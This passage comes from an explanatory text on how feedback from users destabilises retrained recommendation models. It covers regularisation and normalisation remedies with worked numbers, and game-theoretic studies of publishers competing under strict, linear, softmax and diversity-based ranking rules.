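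Retraining now settles from any starting point if the size of b is below 1 + δ, and the prediction settles at q / (1 + δ − b). For a video with q = 3, b = 1.2 and a penalty of δ = 1, if the initial prediction is zero, the next three are 1.5, 2.4 and 2.94 minutes, and the predictions settle at 3.75 minutes.

Adding a penalty of this kind is called regularisation. Engineers normally use it to stop a model from fitting the noise in its training data, but here it dampens the feedback. It also makes the forecast wrong. When the model predicts 3.75 minutes, viewers watch for 3 + 1.2 × 3.75 = 7.5 minutes. The model is a fixed point of the penalised training procedure, but retraining it without the penalty would change it.

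A wrong scale does no harm to a ranking if it is the same for every item. When all videos have the same b, the penalty divides every q by the same positive number, and the order by quality survives. Unequal feedback can reverse the order, as it did for an earlier pair of videos, but a larger penalty reduces this distortion. In the table, the signal is q and the strength is b:

| Penalty δ | Better item (signal 1, strength 0.2) | Worse item (signal 0.9, strength 0.5) |
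|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | 1.80 |
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.263 | 0.257 |

The better item ranks first once δ exceeds 2.2. An operator who doesn't know the feedback strengths cannot determine this threshold, and items of nearly equal quality may need a much larger penalty.

Hardt also describes a shortcut that reveals both unknowns after two rounds of retraining. From three consecutive predictions for an item,

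b = (1 + δ) × (third − second) / (second − first),

q = (1 + δ) × second − b × first.

The video's first three predictions were 0, 1.5 and 2.4 with δ = 1. The formulas correctly give b = 2 × 0.9 / 1.5 = 1.2 and q = 2 × 1.5 − 0 = 3. Because the calculation works for each item separately, an operator could sort by q directly and avoid the reversal in the table without any penalty.

Hardt uses the shortcut mainly to find the stable model of the original problem, q / (1 − b), directly. This is risky for a ranking when b is above 1. If b is 1.2, videos with q = 3 and q = 4 would have stable predictions of −15 and −20 minutes. Watch times can't be negative, and these predictions rank the worse video first.

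The shortcut assumes that the operator knows each average exactly. With real clicks, the differences between rounds soon become smaller than the noise, so the estimate is most reliable while the predictions are still changing quickly. Hardt adds that the ratio no longer measures b alone if quality or feedback changes between rounds.

### Scores and positions

In Hardt's formulas, users respond to the size of the prediction, so a penalty that shrinks the predictions also shrinks the response. But users of a sorted list respond to an item's position, so if the podcast app halves both shows' scores, Harbour is still first and still gets 58% of the clicks.

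For rankings, Hardt proposes normalisation, which rescales all the predictions together to a fixed overall size after each round. If every item has the same positive feedback strength, the predictions converge to the right proportions however strong the feedback is, though stronger feedback slows convergence. Suppose two videos have true qualities of 0.8 and 0.6, the first model scores them 0.6 and 0.8, and the current scores have nine times as much weight as true quality in the next round. Each round then removes about a tenth of the error, and the better video moves to the top after seven rounds.

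Hardt concludes that if a click is 90% due to the display ranking and 10% due to quality, repeated retraining will eventually settle on quality. The podcast app is a counterexample if "display ranking" means a strict order. Hardt's proof assumes that the response rises in proportion to the score, so even a small increase in a lower-ranked item's score brings it some extra clicks. In a sorted list, the item gets no extra clicks until its score passes that of the item above it.

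An operator can bring a list closer to satisfying Hardt's assumption by choosing the top item at random, with probability proportional to its score, as in the earlier remedy for the podcast app. This gives some people a worse list now in order to keep feedback from determining which item ends up on top.

### Publishers who rewrite their documents

Abrupt rankings can also unsettle the people who supply the items. *The Search for Stability* (Madmon, Pipano and colleagues, 2023) models publishers who edit their documents to rank higher. Each publisher wants to rank first but loses utility by moving away from the document it would prefer to publish. A stable state is a Nash equilibrium, in which no publisher can gain by changing only its own document.

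Strict relevance ranking, which always puts the most relevant document first, may have no equilibrium. Suppose two publishers each choose a position between 0, which both prefer, and 1, which is exactly what users want. First place adds 1 to a publisher's payoff, and choosing position x subtracts 0.6 × x². If both start at 0, either can take first place by moving slightly towards 1, and the other can then overtake it. When one reaches 1, its rival could only tie, for a payoff of 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, so the rival returns to 0. The leader can then move almost all the way back to 0 and still rank first, which restarts the cycle. In each cycle, users get increasingly relevant documents until both publishers retreat, and then get poor ones.

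Madmon and colleagues compared this rule with two smoother ones. A linear rule raises a document's chance of first place in proportion to how far its relevance exceeds its rivals' average. They proved that publishers who keep making improvements of at least some minimum size always reach an equilibrium under the linear rule. With ten publishers, however, no document can have more than a 20% chance of first place, so publishers gain little from being more relevant. The softmax rule makes the chance proportional to e^(β × relevance), where a larger β brings it closer to strict ranking. It does not guarantee an equilibrium, and the researchers found a case in which publishers can repeat the same cycle of changes indefinitely.

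In simulations with two publishers, most runs under strict ranking never settled, while every run under the smoother rules did. With β at 5 or 10, softmax gave users more relevant results in the long run than strict ranking, although publishers were worse off. Madmon, Pipano and colleagues (2024) later proved, in *On the Convergence of No-Regret Dynamics in Information Retrieval Games*, that publishers who use no-regret algorithms converge if exposure is proportional to a concave function (one that never curves upwards). The proof does not cover softmax, because its exponential function curves upwards.

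The case against strict ranking depends on how publishers' choices are modelled. *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Information Retrieval Games* (2018) proved that publishers who choose from a finite set of topics reach an equilibrium under strict relevance ranking, but may not reach one under other ranking rules.

Rules that reward variety can be unstable too. Reinman, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026), in *Stability in Competitive Search with Results Diversification*, studied two standard methods, xQuAD and xMMR. The first favours documents on aspects of a query that higher results have not covered, and the second penalises documents that resemble higher results. Both can lack an equilibrium with as few as three publishers. xQuAD does have an equilibrium when users' interests spread symmetrically around an average, but in it every publisher produces the same document.

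Reinman and colleagues propose filling each place in the ranking with the document that benefits users most there, given the documents above it. If publishers earn what users gain, there is always an equilibrium in which the first publisher writes the best document for first place, the second writes the best one to follow it, and so on. The rule leads to an equilibrium with varied documents when it uses the measure of benefit behind xMMR, but with the one behind xQuAD, every publisher still ends up with the same document when interests are symmetric.
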